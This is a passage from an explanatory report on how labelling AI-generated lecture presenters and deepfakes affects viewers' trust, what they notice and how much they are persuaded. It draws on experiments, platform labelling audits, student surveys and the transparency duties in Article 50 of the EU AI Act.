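Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the witness less believable, hoping the warning would then work better. In the first experiment, she spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Based on earlier research, the researchers expected listeners to trust the Indian accent less, but viewers found that version more reliable and less likely to be fake, possibly because British listeners are better at hearing flaws in a synthetic voice with a familiar accent. If so, a synthetic presenter could be harder to spot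 when its accent is foreign to the audience.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. Participants believed the accusation less when she was introduced as a fraudster. The warning reduced her influence by less in that case than when she was introduced as a doctor, because she had less influence to lose. Even together, the fraud introduction and the warning only halved the influence she had when introduced as a doctor without a warning.

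These warnings are not a good guide to how an ordinary AI label on a lesson affects viewers. Both teams told viewers that the video was a deepfake, and Spearing and colleagues added that its content was probably false. A university that labels an accurate lecture "AI-generated presenter" is giving neither warning. Viewers who read that label as a warning about the facts would discount the lesson for no good reason.

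### How credibility can fall while persuasion holds

A label can change how credible a message seems without changing how much it persuades, because people judge the two on different grounds. The label shows where the message came from, which readers can use to judge its accuracy or authenticity. But when asked whether colleges should pay athletes, they are more likely to think of the reasons they have just read, which the label doesn't change. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that messages built on evidence may therefore be less affected by labels than messages that depend on a personal appeal. For example, a label on a synthetic patient who describes "my" recovery from an illness reveals that the speaker never had the experience.

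The difference may also arise partly because any effect on persuasion was too small to detect. In the British experiment, the label lowered rated accuracy by 4.1% of the scale. If persuasion fell in proportion, the 9.74-point shift in the American experiment would shrink by about 0.4 points. Gallegos and colleagues planned for a sample of 1,500 people to detect a 3-point difference, and detecting 0.4 points would take about 56 times as many, or more than 80,000. Persuasion need not follow credibility so closely, but the finding of no significant effect doesn't rule out a small loss. Such a loss would hardly matter in one classroom but could matter in a national vaccination campaign.

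Another problem with fake videos is that people can remember a claim and keep using it after accepting that its source is worthless, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Spearing and colleagues attribute this to the gap that rejecting a claim leaves in the story. For example, viewers who reject an accusation about who caused a crash no longer know who caused it, and they find a discredited answer more satisfying than none.

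In the American experiment, the labelled messages still persuaded people. This was consistent with informed trust, because most people knew what the label told them and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. The same result would be alarming for misleading messages, which the experiment did not test.

The second confession experiment allows a comparison of true and false material. Without warnings, viewers rated guilt almost equally after the real confession (2.18) and the fake one (2.14), a gap of 0.04 points. The fake with the specific warning was rated 0.62, so the gap would have been 1.56 points if only the fake had carried that warning. If both had carried it, the gap would have been 0.67. The warning would therefore have helped viewers tell the two apart most when it marked only the false video. An "AI-generated" label on a synthetic presenter can't do that, because teachers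 use such presenters for correct lessons and could mistakenly use them for wrong ones, and both would carry the same label.

A wrong lesson may therefore keep influencing students even after they learn that its presenter was AI-generated and its explanation was mistaken. The gap theory suggests that a correction should supply the right answer to replace the wrong one. For example, a teacher who withdraws an avatar's claim that the seasons come from the Earth's changing distance from the Sun should explain the tilt of the Earth's axis at the same time.

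## Measurements of whether labels are seen and what they do to unlabelled content

Most trials of AI labels report an average over everyone in the labelled group, including people who never looked at the label, so the average understates the label's effect on people who notice it. Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled content. A student who sees "AI-generated" on Tuesday's lecture may trust Wednesday's unlabelled lecture more, because it has no label, or less, because they now suspect that any lecturer could be AI-generated.

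### Why the average understates the effect

Suppose that one group of students watches an avatar lecture with a label and a similar group watches it without one. In the labelled group, 40% notice the label, and it lowers their credibility rating by 0.5 points. The other 60% give the rating they would have given anyway. The average falls by only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. A researcher who knows the average effect and the share who noticed can work backwards:

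effect on those who notice = average effect / share who notice = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

Dividing the average fall in ratings by the share of people who report noticing the label gives the effect on those people only if the label doesn't affect anyone else. But some people may react to a label and then forget it. Suppose ratings fall by 0.5 among the 40% who report noticing the label and by 0.1 among the other 60%. The average fall is then 0.26, and dividing it by 0.4 gives 0.65 instead of the correct 0.5.

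The calculation also needs an accurate count of who noticed the label, and some people remember labels that were never there. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group did so in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot trial. If 10% of the students without a label made that mistake in the invented example, only about 33% of the labelled group would really have noticed the label, because (40 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.33. The effect on those who noticed would then be 0.6.

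Even a correct result describes only the people who noticed that particular label. They may be more attentive or more suspicious than other viewers, so a larger label that everyone saw might not lower the average by 0.5. Comparing only those who noticed the label with the unlabelled group would undo the random assignment, just as excluding the disbelievers did in the trial with the teaching assistant called Cass. A better design randomly assigns viewers to an ordinary label, a notice they must click to dismiss, or no label, then compares each labelled group with the unlabelled one.

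### How many people remember a label

Few trials report how many people noticed the label, and the figures vary widely. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes a 2024 experiment with disclaimers modelled on Michigan and Florida laws. As many as 37% of respondents did not recall any wording about AI in the advertisement. The table compares that result with two trials described earlier.

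| Notice | Share who recalled it |
|---|---|
| Line under a short text (König and colleagues) | 35% |
| Disclaimer in a political advertisement (Engadget) | 63% or more |
| Page shown for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout a chat (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 98% |
| The same, with a warning about the chatbot's purpose (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 79% recalled the warning |

The trials used different questions and material, so the table is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people remember a notice much better when they have to wait for it than when they can read past it. In the last row, one person in five forgot the part of the notice that had the effect, which is a reason to avoid long notices.

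A trial that finds no effect from a label is hard to interpret if participants weren't asked whether they saw it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants reviewed code, and an AI label did not significantly change how competent they thought the programmer was. The researchers had not asked whether participants saw the label, so they searched the optional comments for terms such as "AI" and "ChatGPT". These terms appeared in 28 of 238 comments on labelled code and 7 of 236 comments on the rest. Some reviewers had clearly noticed the label, but many others could have noticed it without commenting on it.

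The researchers calculate that their trial had a more than 99% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 standard deviations, the size an earlier study had found. If a label had that effect on only the 40% who noticed it, the average effect would be 0.12, which is much harder to detect.

### Where people look

Eye-tracking records where people look, so it doesn't depend on their memory. Advertising researchers used it to study "sponsored" tags before AI labels existed. Chen, Lai and colleagues (*See, trust, and interact*, 2026) used it with 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in Henan, China.

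Each student saw 12 AI-generated items on a monitor. Six were a chatbot's replies to social media posts, and six were news posts with an AI-generated picture. One group saw no labels, another saw simple ones, such as "Image is AI-generated", and a third saw detailed ones. The detailed labels for pictures also included a statement that the AI had "learned from a large number of images" and advice to judge carefully.

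| Average time looking at an item | No label | Simple label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 1.70 seconds | 1.35 seconds | 1.17 seconds |
| News posts with AI-generated pictures | 2.52 seconds | 2.81 seconds | 2.26 seconds |

The simple label increased the time students spent looking at the news posts, and the detailed one reduced it. Chen and colleagues also report that students looked at the simple label itself for longer than the detailed one, and conclude that simple labels may capture attention better. But their measure divides looking time by the label's area, and a longer notice in the same font covers more of the screen. The detailed label could therefore have scored lower even if students looked at it for just as long.

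With the simple label, students trusted the chatbot more and the news posts less. The detailed label made them less willing to share the news. Chen and colleagues found no sign that either label reduced trust in AI generally, but only 54 students gave usable questionnaires. With groups of about 18, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.94 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

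In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, 30 people looked at portraits, some labelled as made by AI or by a human. Labelled faces drew more but shorter looks, and total viewing time did not change. If a caption on a lecture works the same way, reading it would take time away from the lecturer or the slide. The loss would be small if the caption appeared once and larger if it sat beside a diagram.

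### Wording, position and time on screen

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label designs that differed in wording, icon, position and amount of detail. In the study, all ten led people to believe that AI had generated or edited the content. The design changed how much people trusted the label, but not how much they engaged with the post.

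In the first experiment of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, with 3,223 Americans, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in misleading posts by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. Both labels were small banners below the picture. Some participants said they missed the banner at first glance, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

Ambiguous labels made people more inclined to avoid content in two experiments by Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026, *The paradox of AI content labeling*), which involved 760 people using simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. A caption such as "may contain AI" on a lecture could therefore put students off without telling them anything useful.

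Fewer studies have examined the timing of labels. Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, designed laboratory experiments that place a label before, during or after image and video advertisements while recording eye movements. The same design, with a test of learning added, would suit lectures. None of the trials described so far varied how many seconds a label stayed on a video. Duration matters more for lectures than for advertisements, because students who skip the introduction or return to the middle of a recording to revise will miss a label that appears only in the first few seconds.

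### Label fatigue

Label fatigue is a decline in people's response to a label as they see it repeatedly. Each participant in *Labeling AI-generated media online* saw only one post, so the experiments could not detect label fatigue. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that labels may lose some of their effect with repetition, and they call for studies that follow people over time.

Label fatigue could mean that people no longer notice the label, or that they notice it and no longer care. Not caring may be reasonable in a course, because if the avatar's lectures prove accurate week after week, informed trust should rise and the label should stop lowering ratings. Students who no longer notice the label are worse off, because they will also miss changes to it, such as a note that nobody has checked this week's script.

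Over a course, a teacher could measure both whether students notice labels and how labels affect the credibility of unlabelled videos, which a trial in one sitting can't do. In the first and last weeks, the teacher could ask students whether the video they had just watched carried a label, and compare their credibility ratings with those of students whose videos had no label.

### How often platforms apply labels

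Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. In 2025, AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms, found labels on about half of the AI-generated content in TikTok's search results and 23% of it in Instagram's, although the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts. Later that year Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (2026) describes a second audit, in which LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while YouTube labelled about half and Instagram only 15 of 105.

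Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*. In September 2026, they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to four platforms. They also collected 10,722 public posts and checked whether the labels were visible on the post itself or only in its description, which takes a click or two to open.

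| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Labels on public posts visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |

Overall the platforms labelled 61% of the uploads, although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks that free tools could detect. Labels were rarer on the deepfakes that the researchers found by searching for subjects such as war and elections. Of these 43 posts, 14 had a platform label.

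Viewers' failure to notice labels compounds these losses. On YouTube's figures, about 63% of AI-generated videos would get a label and 82% of those labels would be directly visible, so about half of the videos would have a directly visible label. If 40% of viewers noticed it, a label would be noticed in about one viewing in five. An effect of 0.5 among those people would lower the average for AI-generated videos by 0.1. The calculation is rough because it combines eight uploads with a separate sample of posts, and all were short clips rather than lectures. YouTube also introduced a new detection system in May 2026, and labels were much more common on clips uploaded from July onwards.

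Platforms rely partly on creators to label AI content, and creators add roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. But fear of losing viewers gives creators a reason not to label their posts. In *Unspectacular Feed*, one producer of finance content had not disclosed using AI to extend pictures, fearing that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that platforms remove most machine-readable marks from uploaded files, so a lecture that someone downloads and posts elsewhere may lose its label. A notice within the picture survives, but it has to be legible. Of the 141 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts the researchers identified, 31 had a visible mark in the picture, and 14 of those had only a small Gemini symbol in the corner. A teacher who wants students to know about an avatar is better off putting a written notice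 in the video than relying on the platform to label it.

### What a missing label suggests

When only some fakes are labelled, viewers may take the rest for real, a risk called implied authenticity. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this with 877 German Instagram users in *Implied Authenticity Effect* (2026). Everyone saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

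The labels lowered belief that the events shown had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations for labelled pictures, and raised it by about 0.05 for unlabelled ones. The increase is small for any one picture, but it applies to far more pictures because most pictures in a feed have no label.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* measured how AI labels affect belief in true and false claims. In the study, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 social media posts, which paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated pictures. Labels helped slightly when a false claim came with an AI-generated picture. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these posts with a label and 82.1% without. But people in the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims paired with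 AI-generated ones.

Overall, people in those groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true, although the label showed only how the picture was made. However, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found no such spillover with text.

Participants in one group also used the labels to judge AI-generated pictures even when a third of the posts were mislabelled. People could hardly tell accurate labelling from inaccurate labelling. In the mislabelled group, 72% thought that some AI pictures had no label, compared with 67% of the group in which every label was correct.

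### When doubt spreads to real videos

Labels and warnings can also make people doubt genuine material. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, ran an experiment at MIT with 100 people. One group first watched videos that were clearly disclosed as AI-generated, and the other watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The people who had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more, were less confident in their own judgement and felt less socially connected.

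This seems to contradict implied authenticity, but both effects could happen in different settings. The German participants saw labelled and unlabelled pictures mixed together, so a missing label looked like information. The MIT participants saw the AI videos first and may have stayed suspicious when they watched the next set. The MIT trial also can't show whether the disclosure caused the doubt, because no group saw the same AI videos without disclosure. Seeing how realistic the videos were might have been enough to cause it.

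A general warning gives people a reason to be suspicious but doesn't tell them which content to suspect. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Royal Society, 2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues showed British participants five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9% of those who saw four real clips and one deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real clips. Another 365 people were told beforehand that at least one clip was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of them picked only the fake, and nearly half picked several clips.

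Roughly 40% of the people who chose a single clip got it right, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random. The trial doesn't show how much doubt the warning itself caused, because the groups without a warning answered a different question. The phrase "at least one" may also have encouraged people to choose several. But the general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment likewise lowered belief in a real confession.

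### A course with both recorded and synthetic lecturers

A course might use an avatar for three of its ten lectures and a filmed lecturer for the other seven. The university could put one notice at the start saying that some lectures use AI-generated presenters, or label each avatar video.

The single notice is the easier choice, but it leaves students to guess. Lewis and colleagues set out the difficulty as a sum:

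share of suspicions that are right = synthetic videos suspected / (synthetic videos suspected + real videos suspected)

In the Wegmann trial, 54% of viewers thought the fully synthetic lesson had been altered, and 14% thought so of the real one. If 100 students each watched one of the ten lectures chosen at random, about 30 would see an avatar and 70 a filmed lecturer. At those rates, 16 students would correctly suspect an avatar and 10 would wrongly suspect a real lecturer, so 62% of the suspicions would be right. If the notice raised the rates to a hypothetical 80% and 40%, 24 students would correctly suspect an avatar and 28 would wrongly suspect a real lecturer. Students would spot more avatars, but more than half of their suspicions would be wrong.

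Telling people that a set contains both human and AI work can also change how much a label affects their trust. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by a person or by AI. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles, a pattern the researchers call the Replicant Effect. A course taught entirely by avatars might therefore lose less trust than one in which avatars alternate with people, though nobody has tested this with lectures.

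If every avatar video is labelled, students don't have to guess which presenters are AI-generated, and they can correctly infer that the lecturers in the other seven videos are real people. They would be wrong to infer that those lectures are more accurate, or that AI played no part in their scripts. If the university forgets to label one avatar, students have good reason to believe that the presenter is human, and finding out late could reduce their trust more than if the course had used no labels.

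The portrait study gives a reason to label human-made content as well, because viewers who can't check a label against the face have little basis for rejecting a wrong one. In a course, the labels on filmed lectures could say "Recorded by" and the lecturer's name, and those on avatar lectures could say that the presenter is AI-generated and name the person who wrote or checked the script. Students would then not have to guess what a missing label means. However, they would see ten labels instead of three, and may tire of them sooner.

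On this evidence, the best choice is to label every avatar video and promise students at the start of the course that all such videos will be labelled. Students can then infer that an unlabelled lecture was not presented by an avatar, and those who skipped the introduction still have the labels. No trial has compared these arrangements in a real course, so a university that adopts one should ask its students, after several videos, who or what presented them.

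## Surveys, classroom complaints and the cost of being found out

Students say they want to know when AI has made their teaching material, and most would rather learn from a person. Yet they often rate AI videos highly, especially if nobody has told them the videos are AI-generated. A school that discloses its use of an AI presenter should therefore expect to lose some goodwill. Experiments on people who use AI at work suggest it would lose more if someone else revealed it first.

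### Good videos that students would not trust

Ciego, Taneja and colleagues showed 170 computing students at two US universities three short videos about Markdown, a simple way of formatting text (*Student Perceptions And Preferences Regarding AI-Generated Instructional Videos In Computing Education*). The videos were animations with no presenter on screen, and nobody told the students beforehand that AI had made them. Rana gives the detailed results in *What 170 Students Think of AI-Generated Instructional Videos (2026 Study)*, on the website of Knowlify, the company whose software made the videos. Knowlify gave the researchers free credits but, according to Rana, played no part in the design or analysis.

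| Statement in the survey | Agreed | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The videos explained Markdown accurately | 88% | 4.43 |
| I could clearly tell that the videos were AI-generated | 50% | 3.31 |
| I am comfortable with AI videos as material in my courses | 46% | 3.00 |
| I would trust an AI video as much as a human-presented one | 17% | 2.24 |
| I would prefer AI videos to my instructor's recordings | 10% | 2.06 |

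The high rating for accuracy and the low rating for trust are compatible because they cover different videos. The accuracy rating is for three videos on an easy subject, each of which a person had spent about ten minutes checking. The trust rating is for AI videos in general, including unchecked ones. Of the 163 students whose comments the researchers analysed, 94 worried about inaccurate information. One wrote that "although professors can make mistakes, my experience of AI is that it will."

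The survey can't show what effect a label would have had, because no group watched the same videos with one. Rana suggests that viewers liked the videos partly because they had no avatar, but the researchers didn't make an avatar version for comparison.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be making students more relaxed about its use in teaching. Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026), in *From Novelty to Normalisation*, surveyed people at Ulster University every February from 2024 to 2026 and collected 1,314 student responses. In all three years, students wanted to know if an instructor was using AI-created resources. Over that period, their own experience of text generators rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, while their confidence in AI-created teaching resources fell by 0.18. The fall is small, and the researchers recruited a new sample each year, so different kinds of students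 may have answered. "AI-created" could also mean anything from one picture on a slide to a whole lecture.

Ulster requires students to acknowledge any AI use when they submit work. Glessmer (2025), who blogs about university teaching, cites research in which students expected the same openness from their teachers. A university that makes students declare their AI use while hiding its own would be easy to accuse of double standards.

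### A tailored avatar or a generic human

Students may accept an avatar more readily if it offers something a filmed lecturer can't. In *Students Prefer Personalized, AI-Generated Educational Videos Over Non-Personalized, Human-Recorded Videos*, Patterson describes a large online course that relied mainly on videos presented by a HeyGen clone of the instructor. For each of 100 topics, the researchers made one video for students interested in business, one for technology and one for society and biology, and students chose which to watch.

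At the end of the course, 493 students ranked four formats, with 1 as the best. Personalised AI videos had an average rank of 2.26, and generic human recordings had 2.69. When choosing between human and AI versions of the same kind of video, 73.8% preferred the human version. Relevant content therefore mattered more to the students than having a human presenter.

Patterson reports that 88.4% of students put a personalised video first, but this figure includes votes for personalised videos recorded by a human. Those videos did not exist, and the instructor would have had to record 300 of them. Students were therefore comparing a clone whose faults they knew with a human version they had to imagine.

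Geoscience students took a different view in *Personalizing large introductory geoscience classes using AI-generated videos*. In alternate weeks they received a generic AI video, a choice of three personalised AI videos, or a human recording of the generic video. The 322 who answered a survey clearly preferred the human recordings to the AI videos, but preferred personalised AI videos to generic ones. Students on the online course may have got used to the clone after spending most of their time with it, but the difference could equally be due to the subject, the quality of the tailoring or the instructor.

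*Exploring the Acceptance of AI Video Technology in Distance Learning Environments* reports interviews with five college students who took one online module with their instructor and another with the instructor's AI clone. They found the human more engaging and relatable. The clone often seemed detached, and its nearly human appearance made some of them uncomfortable. The sample was small, and because the modules differed, a duller topic might have made the clone seem worse. Still, the complaints resemble those in the Turkish trial.

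### Why a preference is not a measure of learning

Media & Learning's *When AI took over my teaching videos, students enjoyed them less* describes a test of human and AI videos on 447 online workers. The researchers had expected exam results to differ, but they found a difference in enjoyment and not in exam results.

Students can prefer one presenter over another for reasons unrelated to how well the lesson teaches. In the Markdown survey, 17 students worried that AI videos would make their tuition worth less, and 16 worried about having less contact with instructors and teaching assistants. Those are good reasons to want a human lecturer even if an avatar would produce the same exam marks. A ranking also doesn't show how strong a preference is, because a student who slightly favors the human recording ranks it the same as one who can't bear the avatar.

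Students can also misjudge how much they have learned. Seven students in the Markdown survey pointed out that a polished video can make mistakes harder to spot. The surveyed students averaged 4.3 out of 5 on a quiz afterwards, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a human recording would have taught them more.

Preferences can still affect learning if they influence what students watch. In *AI Slop or AI-enhancement?* (2026), an instructor who gave AI-generated media to an English class thought that students paid less attention to the worksheet videos as the semester went on, and blamed fading novelty and the videos' weak link to grades. Nearly half of the students ranked the material for their first assignment highest. A disliked avatar might therefore do little harm in a lecture students need for an exam but more in one they can skip. A teacher could check this by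 randomly assigning the presenter for a whole course, recording how much of each video students watch and testing them some weeks later.

### Thirteen experiments on admitting to AI use

Teachers who use a synthetic presenter may also lose some trust. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. Participants judged people, including supervisors, professors and analysts, and organisations such as investment funds. In every experiment, they placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI in their work than in those who did not.

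The experiment closest to education dealt with marking. Glessmer explains that students trusted a teacher less if the teacher disclosed using AI to grade a test than if the teacher mentioned a teaching assistant or said nothing. Delegation alone can't explain the loss of trust, because a teacher who uses an assistant also delegates the marking.

The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by 16% for the professor, 18% for companies that used AI in advertisements and 20% for graphic designers. If the 16% is a fall in the average rating, it would lower a score of 5 out of 7 to 4.2. It does not mean that one student in six stopped trusting the professor. Such percentages also depend on where the rating scale starts, so they are hard to compare with effects that other trials report in standard deviations.

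Three of the experiments tested whether lost legitimacy explains the fall in trust. Students expect a teacher to do the teaching and marking, though this rule is usually unwritten, and disclosure draws attention to the broken expectation. Glessmer notes that breaking such rules loses much more trust than following them earns. In the 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann first analysed people's written reactions for the concerns they raised. They then ran an experiment in which disclosure lowered perceptions of typicality, commitment and authenticity in turn, and a second experiment confirmed the pattern.

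The last five experiments of the 2025 paper tested other explanations and possible ways round the problem:

- The loss went beyond algorithm aversion. According to Glessmer, the researchers argue that people trust a person who uses AI even less than an AI doing the same job alone, because they are unsure what the person's role was.
- Different wordings did not remove the loss. EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work* adds that calling AI just a tool did not help.
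- Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether or not people already knew about the AI.
- Exposure by a third party lowered trust more than disclosure did.

Disclosing AI use still reduced trust among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but by a smaller amount. People who used AI themselves seemed no more forgiving.

This evidence concerns trust in people who use AI, which differs from trust in a synthetic presenter. Viewers of a company training video with an invented avatar may have no particular person to blame. Labelling a clone of a professor is closer to the experiments, because students learn that their professor has used a substitute. But the professor may still have written every word, whereas a teacher who lets AI grade a test has delegated a judgement about the student. The 16% figure may therefore overstate the loss of trust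 for a lecture.

### A discovery at Staffordshire

In 2025, students on a government-funded coding apprenticeship at the University of Staffordshire, in England, found out for themselves that much of their teaching consisted of AI-generated slides and voiceovers, according to Digital Watch's *AI teaching leaves Staffordshire students frustrated*. They became suspicious when they noticed inconsistent language, odd file names and a voiceover that abruptly changed accent. They raised the matter with staff and said they felt deprived of knowledge.

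The students objected to how heavily the course relied on automated material, so they might have been nearly as unhappy if the university had announced it on the first day. The case is more useful as an example of how students find out, because a more realistic avatar would not have hidden the file names. It doesn't show how often concealment fails, since courses whose students never notice don't reach the news.

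Georgia Tech (2025) announced that its online course on generative AI uses AI, including a digital twin of the instructor, David Joyner. The university presented the technology as a way to keep lessons up to date without going back to the studio. People who dislike the idea can choose not to enrol, but it is harder to avoid for apprentices who discover it partway through their training.

### When concealment costs more than disclosure

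A school deciding whether to label an avatar can compare a certain small loss with a possible larger one. If concealment costs nothing unless someone discovers it, then on average it costs more trust than disclosure when:

probability of discovery > trust lost through disclosure / trust lost through exposure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers students' trust in the school by 0.3 points out of 7 and exposure lowers it by 0.9. The threshold is 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. With a 10% chance of discovery, concealment costs 0.09 points on average and looks better than disclosure. At 50% it costs 0.45 and looks worse. The threshold depends heavily on how much worse exposure is:

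| Invented loss through exposure | Probability above which concealment costs more |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 20% |

Schilke and Reimann found that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does, which means only that the threshold chance of discovery is below 100%. The CDC experiment allows a rough estimate. Late discovery lowered trust in the agency by 0.51 points and an early label probably lowered it by no more than 0.17, which puts the threshold at a third or less. This estimate counts only trust in the institution, and the label also made the posts slightly less credible.

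The chance of discovery grows with the number of videos. If each one has an independent 5% chance that somebody recognises the avatar and tells the class, the chance of discovery over ten videos is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a threshold of 33%, hiding the use of an avatar in one video would reduce trust less than disclosing it, but hiding it in eight or more would reduce trust more. The real chance of discovery is probably higher, because technicians, colleagues and former students may also know.

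Failing to disclose an avatar also does harm when students suspect it but can't prove it. If unconfirmed suspicion lowered trust by an average of 0.1 in a course where nobody ever found out, the threshold in the example would fall from 33% to 25%. A school that claimed the presenter was human would probably do worse than one that said nothing, judging by the learners who didn't believe in "Cass" and put less effort into their programming.

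The calculation is a seriously flawed guide to what a school should do because it assumes that concealment does no harm unless students discover it. Students who mistake an avatar for their professor still trust the lesson, but their trust is based on that mistake. As avatars improve and discovery becomes less likely, the same calculation would give schools more reason to hide their use. A school that wants informed trust would label the avatar even if students could never find out, and the Ulster students say that this is what they want.

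Schools can also reduce the loss from disclosure. Glessmer reports that Schilke and Reimann advise creating a setting in which people accept AI use as normal. A department could agree with students which tasks AI may do and who checks the result. If that halved the invented loss from disclosure to 0.15, the threshold would fall to 17%. The University of Arizona says it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common, and the falling confidence at Ulster suggests that schools shouldn't count on it.

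## What transparency laws require of AI presenters, and whether the evidence supports them

Since 2 August 2026, organisations have generally had to label realistic synthetic presenters shown to people in the European Union, with no exception for teaching. China also requires labels, but laws in New York, California and South Korea do not apply to most recorded lectures. The evidence supports mandatory labels as a way to tell viewers who or what is presenting, but it gives little reason to think that a label alone helps them judge whether the lesson is correct.

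### The duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places some duties on the companies that supply AI systems (providers) and others on the organisations that use them (deployers). HeyGen is a provider, and a university that makes lectures with HeyGen is a deployer.

| Duty | Who has it | Example in teaching | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Provider | An avatar that answers students' questions | 2 August 2026 |
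| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | A hidden watermark in an avatar video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Visibly disclose deep fakes | Deployer | A label on a lecture given by a clone | 2 August 2026 |

The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI covers only systems that respond to them. It applies to a clone that takes questions, like the one Jo and colleagues built, but not to a recorded avatar. The provider must build the notice into the system unless a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI.

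According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, AI systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The other duties had no grace period. Students won't notice the marks, because only software can read them, and the Commission warns deployers that they can't rely on the marks in place of a visible label.

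The university, not the individual lecturer who made the video, must disclose a deep fake. This duty also applies to an American university that offers an online course to students in the EU. A university that buys finished lectures and has no say in how the supplier uses AI is probably not a deployer, because under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that commissions an advertisement on the same terms is not one.

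The exceptions are of little use to teachers. One covers criminal investigations. Another allows a less intrusive notice for deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, but the Commission treats works that are both creative and informative as informative. A dramatised history lesson would therefore probably need an ordinary label.

A third exception, for human review, covers only text. A health agency doesn't have to label an AI-written leaflet about vaccination if a doctor checks it and the agency takes editorial responsibility for it. But the agency must label a video in which a realistic synthetic doctor reads the same words, even if a real doctor checked the script.

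Videos made before 2 August 2026 don't need labels, although the Commission encourages organisations to add them. A university that does only what the law requires could therefore show an unlabelled avatar from 2025 one week and a labelled one the next. Students who have seen the label could reasonably conclude that the older presenter was a real person.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two applies. Each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a state university may face a smaller penalty than a training company.

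The Act also affects research on labels. The Commission excludes AI output used solely for scientific research, so researchers can still show an unlabelled avatar in a laboratory. The exclusion ends when the output serves any other purpose, such as teaching a real course. A European university would therefore have difficulty withholding the label from half of a class, even though that trial would best measure the label's effect on learning.

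### Wording and timing

Viewers must get the information no later than their first exposure to a deep fake, and the requirement applies to each video and each new viewer. The label must be noticeable and distinct from its surroundings. A sentence in the terms of use or a notice behind several layers of menus doesn't count. If people are likely to start watching partway through, the Commission expects further notices later in the video where possible. This suits recorded lectures, which students often revisit.

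A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026, turns these requirements into practical rules. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as a way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. A university that doesn't sign may use another method but must be able to show that its method is adequate.

According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), the capital letters "AI" are enough for a label. On a video, a top corner is a suitable place for it. Audio without pictures needs a spoken notice at the start, and long videos should repeat the label at intervals.

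The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* also describes three free icons: a basic "AI" icon, one for fully AI-generated content, and one for human-made content modified with AI. The "fully AI-generated" icon is for content with no human-created elements or editorial control apart from prompting, so it would be wrong for an avatar that reads a teacher's own script. The teacher should use the basic icon with a few words of explanation. In the Commission's user tests, the basic icon performed better on every measure when a text label accompanied it.

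### Is a synthetic presenter a deep fake?

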